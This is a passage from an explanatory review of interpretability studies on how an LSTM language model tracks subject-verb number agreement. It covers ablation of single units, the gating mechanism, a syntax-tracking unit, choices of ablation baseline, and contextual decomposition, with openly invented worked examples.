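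On 600 sentences, a network guessing at random would usually score within four points of 50%. Drops of 33 and 44 points are much too large to be due to chance, even for the two most extreme of 1,300 units.

If the damaged network always matched the verb to the attractor, it would get every SP and PS sentence wrong and score 0%. A score near 50% means that it still assigns a higher probability to the correct form in about half the sentences. Accuracy alone cannot show whether this is because other units retain a trace of the subject's number or because the network favours certain verb forms. The second explanation is possible because there are only 15 verbs, and the network may assign a higher probability to "greet" than to "greets" but favour the singular form of some other verb.

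### Results that fit less well

The 63.7% accuracy for NounPPAdv sentences in the PS condition is well above chance, although Lakretz and colleagues describe the removals as bringing such conditions to "around chance level". An adverb after the attractor also helps the intact network, raising its accuracy from 92.0% to 99.2%. Perhaps the attractor interferes less when another word separates it from the verb, which would help the damaged network too. If so, the adverb should also help with singular subjects after unit 988 is removed, but accuracy there stays at 54%.

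Even the intact network gets only 68.9% of NamePP sentences like "the boys near Pat greet" right, much less than when the second noun is "car". Without the plural unit it scores 39.9%, which is reliably below chance, so the remaining units bias it towards the singular verb. A possible explanation is that a person's name directly before a verb in Wikipedia is usually that verb's subject.

The CoAdv sentences contain no second noun, yet removing either unit lowers accuracy on them by 16 to 21 points. Removal has no visible effect when two words of adverbs separate the subject from the verb, so the drop appears only with the third word. The units therefore matter for distance as well as for attractors, although the word "and" in the CoAdv template may also contribute to the drop.

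The intact network is also less accurate with a singular subject and a plural attractor (87.2% for SP) than with a plural subject and a singular attractor (92.0% for PS). The authors suggest that it defaults to the more frequent verb form when uncertain. The plural form of an English verb is far more common because it is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you". On this account, the network should still tend towards plural verbs without its plural unit. Instead it gets more than a fifth of the PP sentences wrong, although both nouns in them are plural. Removing the singular unit does not cause a comparable drop in accuracy in the SS condition. In NounPP sentences the remaining units seem, if anything, to favour the singular, so frequency is at best part of the explanation.

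On the Wikipedia sample, removing unit 776, the plural unit, raises the error rate from 6.1% to 24.7%, while removing unit 988, the singular unit, lowers accuracy by less than 10%. Lakretz and colleagues reply that the sample mixes many kinds of sentence, which can hide the effect of a unit that matters in only some of them. This is partly right, but if half the sentences had singular subjects, even a ten-point drop overall would correspond to only a twenty-point drop for those. The singular unit would still matter less in real sentences than in the constructed ones, where removing it lowers accuracy by 33 points. On the same assumption, removing the plural unit would lower accuracy by about 37 points in plural sentences, close to the 44 points in NounPP. There is therefore good evidence that unit 776 matters outside the constructed sentences, but little evidence that unit 988 does.

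### How the gates protect the stored number

Ablation identifies units that the network needs but does not reveal what they do. Lakretz and colleagues therefore worked out how an LSTM unit could carry a number from subject to verb, and then plotted the gates and cell states of the two units to see whether they behave that way. For a singular unit to work, five things should happen:

1. At the subject, the candidate takes clearly different values for singular and plural nouns.
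2. The input gate opens at a singular subject and stays closed at a plural one. After the subject it remains closed until the verb, whatever nouns come in between.
3. The forget gate closes at the subject, which clears out any older value. It then stays open until the verb.
4. The cell state consequently remains steady from the subject to the verb.
5. The output gate opens at the last word before the verb, where the network computes the verb's probability.

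The plotted averages for unit 988 follow this plan closely, as do those for unit 776 with singular and plural swapped. A strongly negative cell state means "singular subject" in unit 988 and "plural subject" in unit 776.

The second step is the hardest because whatever controls the input gate must distinguish a subject from a later noun. In "the boys near the car", the singular unit's input gate has to stay closed at "boys", because the subject is plural, and at "car", even though "car" is singular. If the gate opened for every singular noun, the unit would store the attractor's number and push the network towards "greets". "The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models" traces part of the gate's control to another unit.

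The real units depart from the plan only in that their input gate is still partly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns. In "the car doors", a verb would agree with "doors", so a gate that shut completely after "car" would store the wrong number. The delay does no harm when the subject is a simple noun, because two nouns rarely appear in a row unless they form a compound.

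The stored value fits with this. Just before the verb, the singular unit's cell state is below −1 when the subject is singular. A single word cannot produce this value because the input gate is below 1 and the candidate is above −1, so at least two words must have contributed. A second, smaller addition right after the subject would be enough to explain it.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. At each word, the new cell state is the forget gate *f* times the old state plus the input gate *i* times the candidate. Two cells process "the boy near the cars", and both store −0.95 at "boy". They have the same candidates throughout and the same gates until "cars", where the protected cell keeps its input gate nearly shut while the unprotected cell opens its input gate and closes its forget gate.

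| Word | Candidate | Gates of the protected cell | Protected cell state | Gates of the unprotected cell | Unprotected cell state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | −0.95 | *i* = 1, *f* = 0 | −0.95 | *i* = 1, *f* = 0 | −0.95 |
| near | 0.10 | *i* = 0.03, *f* = 0.98 | −0.93 | *i* = 0.03, *f* = 0.98 | −0.93 |
| the | 0.10 | *i* = 0.03, *f* = 0.98 | −0.91 | *i* = 0.03, *f* = 0.98 | −0.91 |
| cars | 0.90 | *i* = 0.03, *f* = 0.98 | −0.86 | *i* = 0.95, *f* = 0.05 | 0.81 |

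For the protected cell, the last step is 0.98 × (−0.906) + 0.03 × 0.90 = −0.861. The plural noun moves the stored value toward zero by only 0.027, and the forget gate moves it by another 0.018. For the unprotected cell, the step is 0.05 × (−0.906) + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.810, so the cell now holds the number of "cars" and almost nothing of "boy".

The sign changes only if both gates change. If the unprotected cell had opened its input gate but kept its forget gate at 0.98, the old and new values would have nearly cancelled, leaving −0.03. The network would have lost the subject's number without replacing it with the attractor's.

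The forget gate also limits how long the unit can retain a stored value. At 0.98 per word, with nothing added, the value halves after about 34 words. At 0.90, it halves in fewer than seven, so even a slightly lower gate value would make the unit much less useful in long sentences.

### From the stored value to the verb

Every word in the vocabulary receives a score, which is the weighted sum of the second layer's outputs plus a constant. For two forms of a verb, the scores determine the ratio of the probabilities:

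$$\ln\frac{P(\text{greets})}{P(\text{greet})} = \sum_j \left(w_{\text{greets},j} - w_{\text{greet},j}\right) h_j + \text{constant}.$$

Here *h* with index *j* is the output of unit *j*, and the *w* are its weights to the two words. The singular unit's output is negative for a singular subject, so its weights to singular verbs should also be negative to give a positive score. Its weights to plural verbs should be positive.

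Lakretz and colleagues plotted the weights from units 776 and 988 to all the verbs in their data. For each unit, the weights to singular forms and the weights to plural forms fall into two separate groups, with the signs that the negative code requires. The weights from units 651 and 1300, which they picked arbitrarily for comparison, do not separate this way. This check is independent of the ablation because it uses only the trained weights, not accuracy on a test. It also makes sense that both units are in the second layer, since only that layer connects directly to the output vocabulary.

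In the invented example, if the output gate is fully open, the protected cell's output is tanh(−0.86), or about −0.70. If the weight to "greets" is −0.8 and the weight to "greet" is +0.8, the unit raises the score of "greets" by 0.56 and lowers the score of "greet" by the same amount. On its own, this difference of 1.12 makes "greets" about three times as likely as "greet".

Suppose that the other units, influenced by "cars", favour "greet" by 0.5. With the unit in place, the network still favours "greets" by 0.62. With the unit's output fixed at zero, the network favours "greet" by 0.5 and makes an agreement error. If the other units had favoured "greets", as they might in "the boy near the car", removing the unit would have reduced the margin without changing the answer. This may explain why removing unit 988 has such a large effect in the SP condition and hardly any in the SS condition.

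The dashes in the results table don't rule out smaller effects. Accuracy depends only on which form gets the higher probability, so a unit can push the network toward the correct form on easy sentences without its removal causing any errors. In a later paper on Italian, Lakretz and a partly different team also recorded the correct form's share of the two forms' combined probability, which reveals these smaller changes.

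### Is zero a neutral value?

Ablation replaces a unit's output with another value, and the result depends on that value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures how necessary a language model's components are for particular tasks. It notes that zero is not inherently a neutral state for a component, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation, which replaces the component's activation with its average over a set of inputs. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, this deletes whatever varies across those inputs and keeps whatever is constant. For the NounPP task, averaging over all four conditions would delete the subject's number and keep anything the unit contributes to every sentence.

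Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways that replacing a value can do harm. It can delete information that the model needs, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also disrupt the rest of the model by inserting misleading information or a combination of values that never occurred in training, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. They tested this in GPT-2-small, a transformer, on sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage done by zero and 33.0% of the damage done by the mean, so most of the damage from zero ablation there was spoofing. Li and Janson list the 2019 LSTM study among those that used zero.

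These percentages do not apply directly to LSTM units, because the components in GPT-2-small were whole attention heads and processing blocks, each with many output values, whereas an LSTM unit has a single output between −1 and 1. Zero is also an ordinary value for an LSTM unit, since a closed output gate produces it. Setting components to zero can also do significantly less damage than setting them to their mean, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found in image classifiers.

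For the two number units, the choice probably matters more for their names than for their importance. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, describe the English units as "uni-polar", meaning that each is specialised in one number. Suppose, then, that the singular unit outputs −0.70 for a singular subject and 0 for a plural one, so that its mean is −0.35. With the invented weights from above, its push towards "greets" is:

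| Subject | Unit intact | Output set to zero | Output set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 1.12 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Plural | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |

Setting the unit's output to zero harms performance only on sentences with singular subjects, because the output is already zero in the others. Setting it to the mean halves the push toward the singular verb in singular sentences and adds the same amount of push in plural ones, so the unit would appear to matter for both numbers. Both results are valid, because the unit holds a large value only for singular subjects, but the network also makes "greets" less likely when the output is zero.

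Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, found such a pattern using a gradient-based method on the same network and sentences. The same two units stood out, which is good independent support for the search. Lu and colleagues number them 125 and 337 in the second layer, counting from zero in each layer. But both units influenced the verb whether the subject was singular or plural. Lu and colleagues suggest that the 2019 study assigned each unit a single grammatical number because it treated zero as a neutral state. The calculation above makes this explanation plausible.

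Removing unit 988 could cause spoofing in the LSTM when the subject is singular. Unit 988 is then normally negative and unit 776 near zero, so the removal leaves both near zero, as if the sentence had neither a singular nor a plural subject. The network may rarely be in that state shortly before a verb, and some of the loss in accuracy could come from the unusual state itself. Lakretz and colleagues do not report the same search with units set to their average values, which would have been an easy check. Still, unusual values alone would be unlikely to explain why removal lowers accuracy for one number and not the other, and why the gates and outgoing weights are consistent with that pattern.

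### Backup copies and spread-out codes

Removing one unit at a time will miss any number unit whose function another unit can take over. Testing every pair would reveal such copies, but 1,300 units make 844,350 pairs. Single-unit removal would also miss number information spread thinly over a hundred units, since removing any one of them would not reduce accuracy by the 10% needed to appear in the table.

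Researchers have since documented backups of this kind in transformers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that when an experimenter disables an attention head, a component that moves information between words, later parts of the model often partly compensate. This can make important heads look unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures the problem in GPT-2-small, where earlier work had identified three main heads for choosing the right name and eight backups. It ranks the 141 heads other than the main three by the effect of removing each from the intact model. A backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When it instead ranks the heads by how much each one's importance grows after the three main heads are removed, the figure is 94%.

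In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) raise the same concern about inferring function from brain damage. They disabled every node and link of a small network that played an arcade game, one at a time. They then disabled them in combinations, because interacting elements often produce a function together.

The NounPP results still show that the network has no adequate replacement for unit 776 with plural subjects or for unit 988 with singular ones, at least when an attractor follows. The objection weakens the claim about the other 1,298 units. Lakretz and colleagues write that two units "largely" manage long-distance number, and they compare them to "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each respond to one specific thing, such as a person's grandmother. But all of their ablation results would be compatible with a long-distance code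 elsewhere in the network that is too weak or too well backed up to show when units are removed one at a time. They did look for number in the rest of the network and found it, though in a form that is lost at the next noun. In their paper on Italian networks, they also remove several units at once, starting with those that have the largest individual effects, but this could still miss a true backup that ranks low in that order.

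A study of French suggests that a search for single units may find only half of the code. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, disabled single units in eight LSTMs and tested whether an adjective or participle still matched its noun in gender. This impaired feminine agreement far more than masculine. They suggest that the networks treat the masculine as the default and encode it redundantly or diffusely, so removing one unit has little effect. The English network does not show such a clean split, because the singular and the plural each have a unit whose removal severely impairs agreement when an attractor follows. But the milder losses in its SS condition could have a similar cause.

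### What the constructed sentences leave out

Ablation can identify only units that affect agreement in the test sentences. If Lakretz and colleagues had relied on the Wikipedia sample, they would have found the plural unit and probably missed the singular one. As they argue, this is a good reason to use carefully constructed sentences. In a controlled set, the experimenter can change the number of one noun and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with sentences taken from Wikipedia.

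However, because the sentences are controlled, the 600 in a condition share only 15 verbs. Each verb appears about 40 times, so a peculiarity of one verb affects many sentences, and there is less independent evidence than the figure of 600 suggests. This could shift a score by a few points, but it can hardly account for a drop of 44.

A more serious limit is that the subject is the first noun in every sentence, so the ablations cannot rule out the first-noun rule. The authors left out agreement across relative clauses for now because such clauses contain a second verb with its own subject. The plots of the NounPP task cannot rule out the rule either, because a gate that opened only once, at the first noun, would look the same as one that responded to grammar. The authors argue against the rule using evidence about what drives the gates.

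### Other networks

The result might also be a fluke of the one trained network. A footnote in the paper reports that the key findings held for the same model trained from different random starting points and with different training settings. It does not specify which findings these were, how many networks were trained or how large the effects were, and it leaves a fuller study to future work. The footnote makes a fluke less likely but does not show how typical it is for a network to have two separate units.

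In the French study, Sukumaran and colleagues trained their eight networks from several random starting points, some with shared input and output weights and some without. In each network they found between one and five units out of 1,300 whose removal significantly disrupted gender agreement, in some constructions by more than 40%. The units differed between networks. In one, a single unit affected gender agreement with both singular and plural nouns, while in others separate units affected singular and plural nouns. So these networks also relied on a few units for gender agreement in French, but the pair of units 776 and 988 may be only one of the arrangements that training produces.

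## Short-range number units and the syntax unit

Removing the singular unit or the plural unit does no visible harm in short sentences such as "the boy most probably greets". Other parts of the Gulordava network must therefore carry the subject's number when the verb is close. Something must also control the gates of the two units so that they let in the subject's number and block an attractor's. In the second half of their 2019 paper, Lakretz and colleagues trace much of the short-distance information to ten other units and part of the gate control to unit 1150. Their evidence for the ten units is good, but their evidence for unit 1150 is only suggestive because they did not run the experiment that would test it most directly.

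### A code that flips at the next noun

Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the cell states of all units except the two long-range ones. The classifier learned to tell singular from plural subjects when the network read the subject. They then tested it at the other words of the sentence, as Giulianelli and colleagues had done, but only on SP and PS sentences.

They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen sentence with a plural subject a higher score for "plural" than a randomly chosen sentence with a singular subject. The AUC is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0.5 for one that guesses, and 0 for one that always ranks the two sentences the wrong way round.

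In "the boy near the cars", the AUC stayed fairly high up to the second "the" and fell to zero around "cars", where the units encoded the attractor's number instead of the subject's. This is detectable because the test used only SP and PS sentences. In these, the last noun always differs in number from the subject, so a code for the last noun's number scores 0. Across all four conditions, the same code would score about 0.5, making it indistinguishable from a code that had lost the number information. Classifiers trained on either long-range unit alone stayed accurate throughout.

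The attractors came from a separate list of location nouns. The classifier responded to their number even though it had not met them in training, so it had not just memorised which subject nouns were plural. It also did better than the subject classifiers of Giulianelli and colleagues, which did poorly at later words. This may be because Giulianelli and colleagues used varied text from Wikipedia, while Lakretz and colleagues used one template with a small vocabulary.

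### Ten short-range units

Among the remaining units, Lakretz and colleagues identified ten short-range number units, all in the second layer, that behave like the whole group. Their output weights form separate clusters for singular and plural verb forms, as those of units 776 and 988 do. When the subject appears, its number can be decoded from each unit's cell state with an AUC above 0.9, but the cell state switches when an attractor arrives. In a later study, Lakretz and colleagues also found ten short-range number units in the Italian network that Gulordava's group had released.

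Removing units one at a time had not revealed the short-range units, presumably because the others can compensate for the loss of any one. Lakretz and colleagues removed all ten together, and then all ten plus the two long-range units. For comparison, they removed 1,000 random sets of the same size. On all the easier tasks, both removals reduced accuracy significantly more than the random ones did (p < 0.01), meaning fewer than ten of the 1,000 random sets reduced it as much.

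The paper does not report how large the reductions were, and they could be small. The intact network makes almost no errors on these tasks, and removing a random dozen of its 1,300 units will seldom change that, so a loss of even a few points could stand out. The random sets are also a weak comparison. Most units probably have little influence on the choice between "greet" and "greets", but the experimenters picked these ten partly because their output weights separate the two forms. A better control would have been ten units with equally large output weights that do not separate them.

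Lu and colleagues dispute that short-range and long-range agreement depend on different units. By their gradient-based measure of influence, units 776 and 988 are the only important ones in short sentences too. On this view, "long-range" is the wrong name for them. However, their figures are compatible with other units also being important. In plural sentences with nothing between subject and verb, unit 776 had more influence than a randomly chosen unit in 97% of comparisons, which suggests that, on average, about 20 of the other 648 units had more influence than unit 776.

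The two results are compatible anyway, because a unit can have a large influence without being necessary. In the last section's invented example, the singular unit favours "greets" by 1.12. If each of the ten short-range units adds 0.05 in "the boy greets", the singular unit has by far the largest influence, but the others still favour "greets" by 0.5 without it. In "the boy near the cars", the short-range units favour "greet" instead, and the network needs the singular unit to outweigh them. Units 776 and 988 would then be active at every distance but necessary only at long ones.

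Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units almost always hold the correct number, even when the network gives the wrong verb form the higher probability. They suspect that the short-range units outweigh the long-range units in these cases. They based the observation on inspection, gave no figures, and left the interaction between the two groups to future work. If they are right, many agreement errors happen at the last step, when the network adds up the evidence for each verb form, even though the correct number is still stored. Giulianelli and colleagues had found that errors often begin at the subject, so the two studies may be describing different errors, Lakretz's in constructed sentences and Giulianelli's in natural ones.

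### Counting open nodes

The gates of a long-range unit can protect the subject's number only if the network has some signal that the subject's verb has not arrived yet. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure in general, without using agreement to find them. They measured structure by the number of open nodes in the syntactic tree at each word, a measure borrowed from neuroscience. This is roughly the number of words and finished phrases that still have to join into something larger.

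Their example is "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing". The table gives their count for each word and the pieces that produce it.

| Word | Pieces waiting to join | Open nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | Ten | 1 |
| really | Ten + really | 2 |
| ecstatic | Ten + really + ecstatic | 3 |
| cousins | Ten + [really ecstatic] + cousins | 3 |
| of | the same + of | 4 |
| four | the same + four | 5 |
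| teachers | the same + teachers | 6 |
| are | [Ten … teachers] + are | 2 |
| quickly | the same + quickly | 3 |
| laughing | the same + laughing | 4 |

At "cousins" the count stays at 3 because "really ecstatic" now counts as one piece. At "are" it falls from 6 to 2 because the whole subject phrase is complete and also counts as one piece.

The count tends to rise with every word, so a unit that only counted words would seem to track structure. To prevent this, Lakretz and colleagues generated 300 random sentences for each length from 2 to 25 words. They then sampled words in positions 7 to 12 with counts from 3 to 8, covering all 36 combinations evenly so that a word's position did not predict its count. This left 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences, or about 112 for each combination.

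They then fitted a linear regression, which predicts the count *d* from the outputs *h* of all 1,300 units:

$$\hat d = b + \sum_j w_j h_j .$$

The fit minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on the squared weights, which discourages large weights that fit only noise. On words held out from the fitting, the regression explained 85% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.85). With counts spread evenly from 3 to 8, the typical error is about two-thirds of a node. Adding word frequency to the regression made almost no difference.

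The network therefore has a good running estimate of depth, even though it was trained without trees. But the sample includes only words with a count of 3 or more. When a sentence opens with its subject, a verb directly after the subject phrase has a count of 2, as "are" does. The regression therefore never used the words where the subject phrase ends and the verb appears, which is the point that matters most for agreement.

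### Removing the syntax units together

A few units had regression weights more than three standard deviations from the mean, and Lakretz and colleagues call these syntax units. A large weight doesn't prove that a unit plays a role in syntax. When several units vary together, a regression can divide the weight among them in many ways, and a unit may get a large weight only because it cancels noise in another. The cutoff also isn't very strict, because three or four of 1,300 weights would exceed it by chance if they followed a bell curve.

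Because the weights were hard to interpret, the researchers also removed the syntax units as a group and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing each of 1,000 random sets of units of the same size.

| Test sentences | p |
|---|---|
| NounPP, SP | < 0.001 |
| NounPP, PS | 0.052 |
| NounPPAdv, SP | 0.011 |
| NounPPAdv, PS | 0.034 |
| Wikipedia sample | 0.024 |

All five results are in the same direction, but only the first row has a p-value below 0.01, the threshold set by a common correction for running five tests. As with the short-range units, the paper does not report the size of the losses. It is reasonable to conclude that the group contributes to agreement across an attractor, but because the group includes unit 1150, the results do not show which members are responsible.

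### The behaviour of unit 1150

Unit 1150 had one of the largest weights in the regression. Its cell state rises from the subject to the verb and drops abruptly afterwards. Lakretz and colleagues plotted this activity for sentences with two adverbs, such as "the boy most probably greets the guy", and for NounPP sentences. The other syntax units showed no clear pattern.

Unit 1150 seems to signal that a subject's verb has not yet appeared, which is more specific than depth and more useful for agreement. Depth alone does not account for this curve. In the sentence with two adverbs, the count of open nodes keeps rising after the verb, since "greets", "the" and "guy" each add to it, but the unit's activation drops there.

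The most interesting plots are of sentences with relative clauses, which Lakretz and colleagues wrote for the purpose. They label these subject relatives, as in "the boy that likes the cars greets". The unit stays active past the first verb, "likes", and drops only after the second, as it should. In sentences with two such clauses, where two nouns and two verbs come between the subject and the main verb, it again drops only after the main verb. A rule such as "stay active until the next verb" would fail on these sentences.

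### Connections to the number units

The output weights of unit 1150 do not separate singular from plural verbs, so any contribution it makes to agreement has to go through other units. Lakretz and colleagues examined the weights from the second layer's units to the input and forget gates of the two number units. They multiplied each weight by the highest output that the sending unit reached in the NounPP task, because a large weight from a unit that is hardly ever active has little effect. They then expressed the connections from unit 1150 as z-scores, the number of standard deviations from the average connection:

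| Gate | Unit 776 (plural) | Unit 988 (singular) |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | +8.1 | +11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

Unit 1150 has the strongest connection to each of these four gates. Its output is positive between the subject and the verb, which pushes both forget gates towards 1 and both input gates towards 0. The number units therefore keep their stored values when new nouns appear. At the end of the dependency, its output turns negative and the effects reverse, so a new value replaces the old one. Lakretz and colleagues call the positive output a "remember flag" and the negative output an "update flag".

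For a forget gate, the computation is

$$f_t = \sigma\left(W\,h^{1150}_{t-1} + \text{other inputs}\right).$$

In this made-up example, the weight *W* is +4 for the forget gate and −4 for the input gate, and the other inputs cancel out. A singular unit stores −0.95, and a plural noun arrives with a candidate value of 0.90.

| Output of unit 1150 | Forget gate | Input gate | New cell state |
|---|---|---|---|
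| +0.75 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.86 |
| −0.75 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0 (unit removed) | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.03 |

The gates respond to unit 1150's output one step late, after the previous word. At "boy", they receive its output from before the subject, which is low, so the number can enter. At "near", they receive its output from just after "boy", when it has only begun to rise. The number units' input gates may therefore be partly open at the word after the subject as a side effect of this delay, and not because it helps with compound nouns.

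Unit 1150 alone cannot control the number units' input gates, because it sends the same signal to both units, and at a singular subject only the singular unit's gate should open. The difference must come from information about the noun itself. The paper's abstract accordingly describes the number units as only "partially controlled" by units that track structure.

### How the two number units inhibit each other

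Units 776 and 988 are also connected to each other, with positive weights to both the input and forget gates. Each unit inhibits the other when active, because its output is then negative, and a negative output times a positive weight pushes the other unit's gates shut.

In "the boys near the car", the plural unit is strongly negative. This lowers the singular unit's input gate, which helps to keep "car" out, and its forget gate, which clears any old value. The singular unit is near zero and has little effect on the plural unit. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the mutual inhibition makes the network more likely to signal one number unequivocally. The inhibition may be stronger in one direction, though, because they report z-scores above 3 only for the connections from the plural unit to the singular one.

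The inhibition makes the earlier ablations harder to interpret, because removing the plural unit also removes its effect on the singular unit's gates. The singular unit could then store the number of a singular attractor and push the model towards the singular verb. This may account for part of the 44-point drop for PS sentences and help explain why accuracy on sentences like "the boys near Pat greet" falls below chance. It would not explain the errors in PP sentences, which have no singular noun.

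### Is the mechanism syntactic?

Lakretz and colleagues conclude that superficial heuristics cannot entirely explain agreement in the network, which has "to some extent" learned to use syntactic structure. Their best argument is that two separate searches found connected units. They found the number units by ablation on agreement sentences, and unit 1150 by regression on syntactic depth in other sentences. If unit 1150 were unrelated to agreement, its having the strongest connection to all four gates would be a remarkable coincidence.

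The z-scores show that unit 1150 is the strongest single influence on the gates within its layer, but not that it determines what the gates do. The second layer has 650 units, so each gate also receives input from 649 others. If those units were all at full strength and their inputs had random signs, the inputs would typically sum to about 25 standard deviations (the square root of 649), more than any of the four connections from unit 1150. The real sum is probably smaller, because the units rarely all reach full strength together. Each gate also receives input from the first layer and has a fixed offset.

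The one-at-a-time ablation raises a more serious doubt, because removing unit 1150 had no effect comparable to removing unit 776 or 988. In the invented example, setting unit 1150 to zero leaves the gates half open, and the first attractor erases the stored number. If the real network depended on unit 1150 that much, removing it should have been about as harmful as removing both number units. Other inputs must therefore be able to control the gates without it, at least in NounPP sentences. The paper does not report separate accuracy for the network without unit 1150, so removing it may still have had a moderate effect.

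An experiment could test the connection directly by setting only the four weights from unit 1150 to zero, leaving the unit's other effects intact. If the account is right, the number units should then begin to store attractors, and accuracy should fall in SP and PS sentences but not in short ones. A second experiment could force the unit's output to be negative just before "cars", which should make the number units accept the attractor. Lakretz and colleagues report neither test. They infer the function of the connections from the weights and the timing of the unit's activity.

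The relative clauses do not settle the matter either, because the paper has only plots of them and no ablations. In a subject relative such as "the boy that likes the cars greets", both verbs agree with the first noun, so a network that carried that noun's number to the end would get both right. Unit 1150 would still need to recognise the main verb somehow, so the plots do count against the simplest version of the first-noun rule. A sentence such as "near the cars, the boy greets the guy" would be more informative. If the unit tracks subjects, it should stay low at "cars" and rise at "boy".

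The activity of unit 1150 could also reflect a learned expectation about length. Linzen and Leonard had found that their networks treated relative clauses as short, whatever the clause contained. Each plot for unit 1150 averages over sentences with the same template, so the main verb always comes at the same position. A unit that held its activity for a few words after "near", and for longer after "that", could produce similar curves. Adding adjectives inside the clause would separate the two explanations, because a unit that follows the structure should hold its activity until the main verb, however late it comes.

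Later work has not closed these gaps. Lu and colleagues studied the same English network without testing unit 1150. Lakretz and colleagues did not search for syntax units in their Italian study because they lacked suitable resources. They argue that similar units must control the Italian number units, since the network handles long-distance agreement correctly. This follows only if the number units need such a controller, which is the point in dispute.

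More direct evidence comes from French. In the network that Sukumaran and colleagues examine most closely, removing unit 958 alone impairs gender agreement across attractors and over longer distances. The unit's activity persists across the clause, and it separates the genders and numbers less clearly than the gender units do. It therefore looks like a structure-tracking unit that the network needs. But Sukumaran and colleagues list no such unit for six of their eight networks, and they do not analyse how unit 958 connects to the gender units.

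## Tracing the subject's contribution through the same network

Ablation shows that the Gulordava network needs units 776 and 988, but it doesn't show how much of the network's preference for a verb form comes from the subject. Two studies traced the subject's contribution through the intact network. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found that the network predicts a plural verb because of a plural subject, but a singular verb largely by default. Lu and colleagues followed the subject's number along the network's internal connections to the verb. Their results suggest that many agreement errors occur because the attractor's influence outweighs the subject's.

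### Dividing each state in two

Jumelet and colleagues built on contextual decomposition, a method that James Murdoch, Peter Liu and Bin Yu introduced in 2018. The experimenter chooses a phrase, such as "the boy", and runs the sentence through the network as usual. At every word, the method divides each cell state and each output into a part that stems from the phrase and a part that stems from everything else:

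$$c_t = c_t^{\text{in}} + c_t^{\text{out}}, \qquad h_t = h_t^{\text{in}} + h_t^{\text{out}}.$$

A verb's score is a weighted sum of the second layer's outputs plus a constant, so it divides in the same way. The inside part is the phrase's contribution to that score.

The functions σ and tanh complicate this, because the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. For example, if a tanh receives 1.0 from the subject and 0.5 from a bias term, one of the offsets *b* that the network adds at every word regardless of the input, the result is tanh(1.5), or 0.905. If the subject's input is added first, the subject accounts for tanh(1.0) = 0.762 and the bias term for the remaining 0.144. If the bias term is added first, it accounts for 0.462 and the subject for 0.443. Averaging over both orders gives 0.602 for the subject and 0.303 for the bias term. This average is called a Shapley value, after a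 method in game theory for dividing the proceeds of a game among its players.

Gates cause another difficulty because they multiply values. Once every quantity is divided, the update of the cell state becomes

$$(f^{\text{in}} + f^{\text{out}} + f^{\text{bias}})(c^{\text{in}} + c^{\text{out}}) + (i^{\text{in}} + i^{\text{out}} + i^{\text{bias}})(\tilde c^{\,\text{in}} + \tilde c^{\,\text{out}} + \tilde c^{\,\text{bias}}),$$

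which multiplies out to 6 + 9 = 15 terms. Some of them mix sources. If "boy" has stored a value and "near" keeps the forget gate open, the product contains a value from the subject and a gate setting from another word. The 2018 method counts this term as outside the phrase, so the subject loses credit for a number that is still in storage.

When the subject supplies the value and other words set the gate, the generalised version counts the resulting term as part of the subject's contribution. Jumelet and colleagues reason that the subject determines the form of the verb, while the words in between determine when the network should use that information. If the subject sets the gate and the value comes from elsewhere, the method does not count the term as the subject's. Experimenters can also select other sets of terms, for instance only those that come from the biases.

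### The singular default

Jumelet and colleagues applied this method to the sentences that Lakretz and colleagues had used for ablation. They recalculated agreement accuracy from selected parts of the two verb scores. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Task | Condition | Full network | Subject only | Bias terms only | Subject without bias terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | S | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
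| Simple | P | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| NounPP | SS | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| NounPP | SP | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| NounPP | PS | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| NounPP | PP | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |
| NamePP | PS | 68.9 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 99.9 |

The "subject only" column includes terms in which the subject's contribution combines with a bias term, and the last column leaves those out. All the columns include the constants that the output layer adds to each word's score.

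When the subject is plural, its contribution alone is enough to choose the right verb in every NounPP sentence. The bias terms alone favour the singular verb in at least 93% of the sentences in each NounPP condition, even when both nouns are plural. Jumelet and colleagues call this default reasoning, meaning that the network predicts a singular verb unless there is enough evidence for a plural one. The contributions of individual words fit this description. The subject contributed most to the plural verb in PS sentences, but its contribution to the singular verb in SP sentences was relatively low, and much of the singular verb's score came from words that have no number.

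A singular subject still has some effect. Without the bias terms, it leads to the right verb in 72.7% of SS sentences and 60.5% of SP sentences. Leaving out the output constants too raises these figures to 88.7% and 83.5%. These results show only a weaker signal from singular nouns, although Jumelet and colleagues write that the network without bias terms has "a strong preference towards plural verbs".

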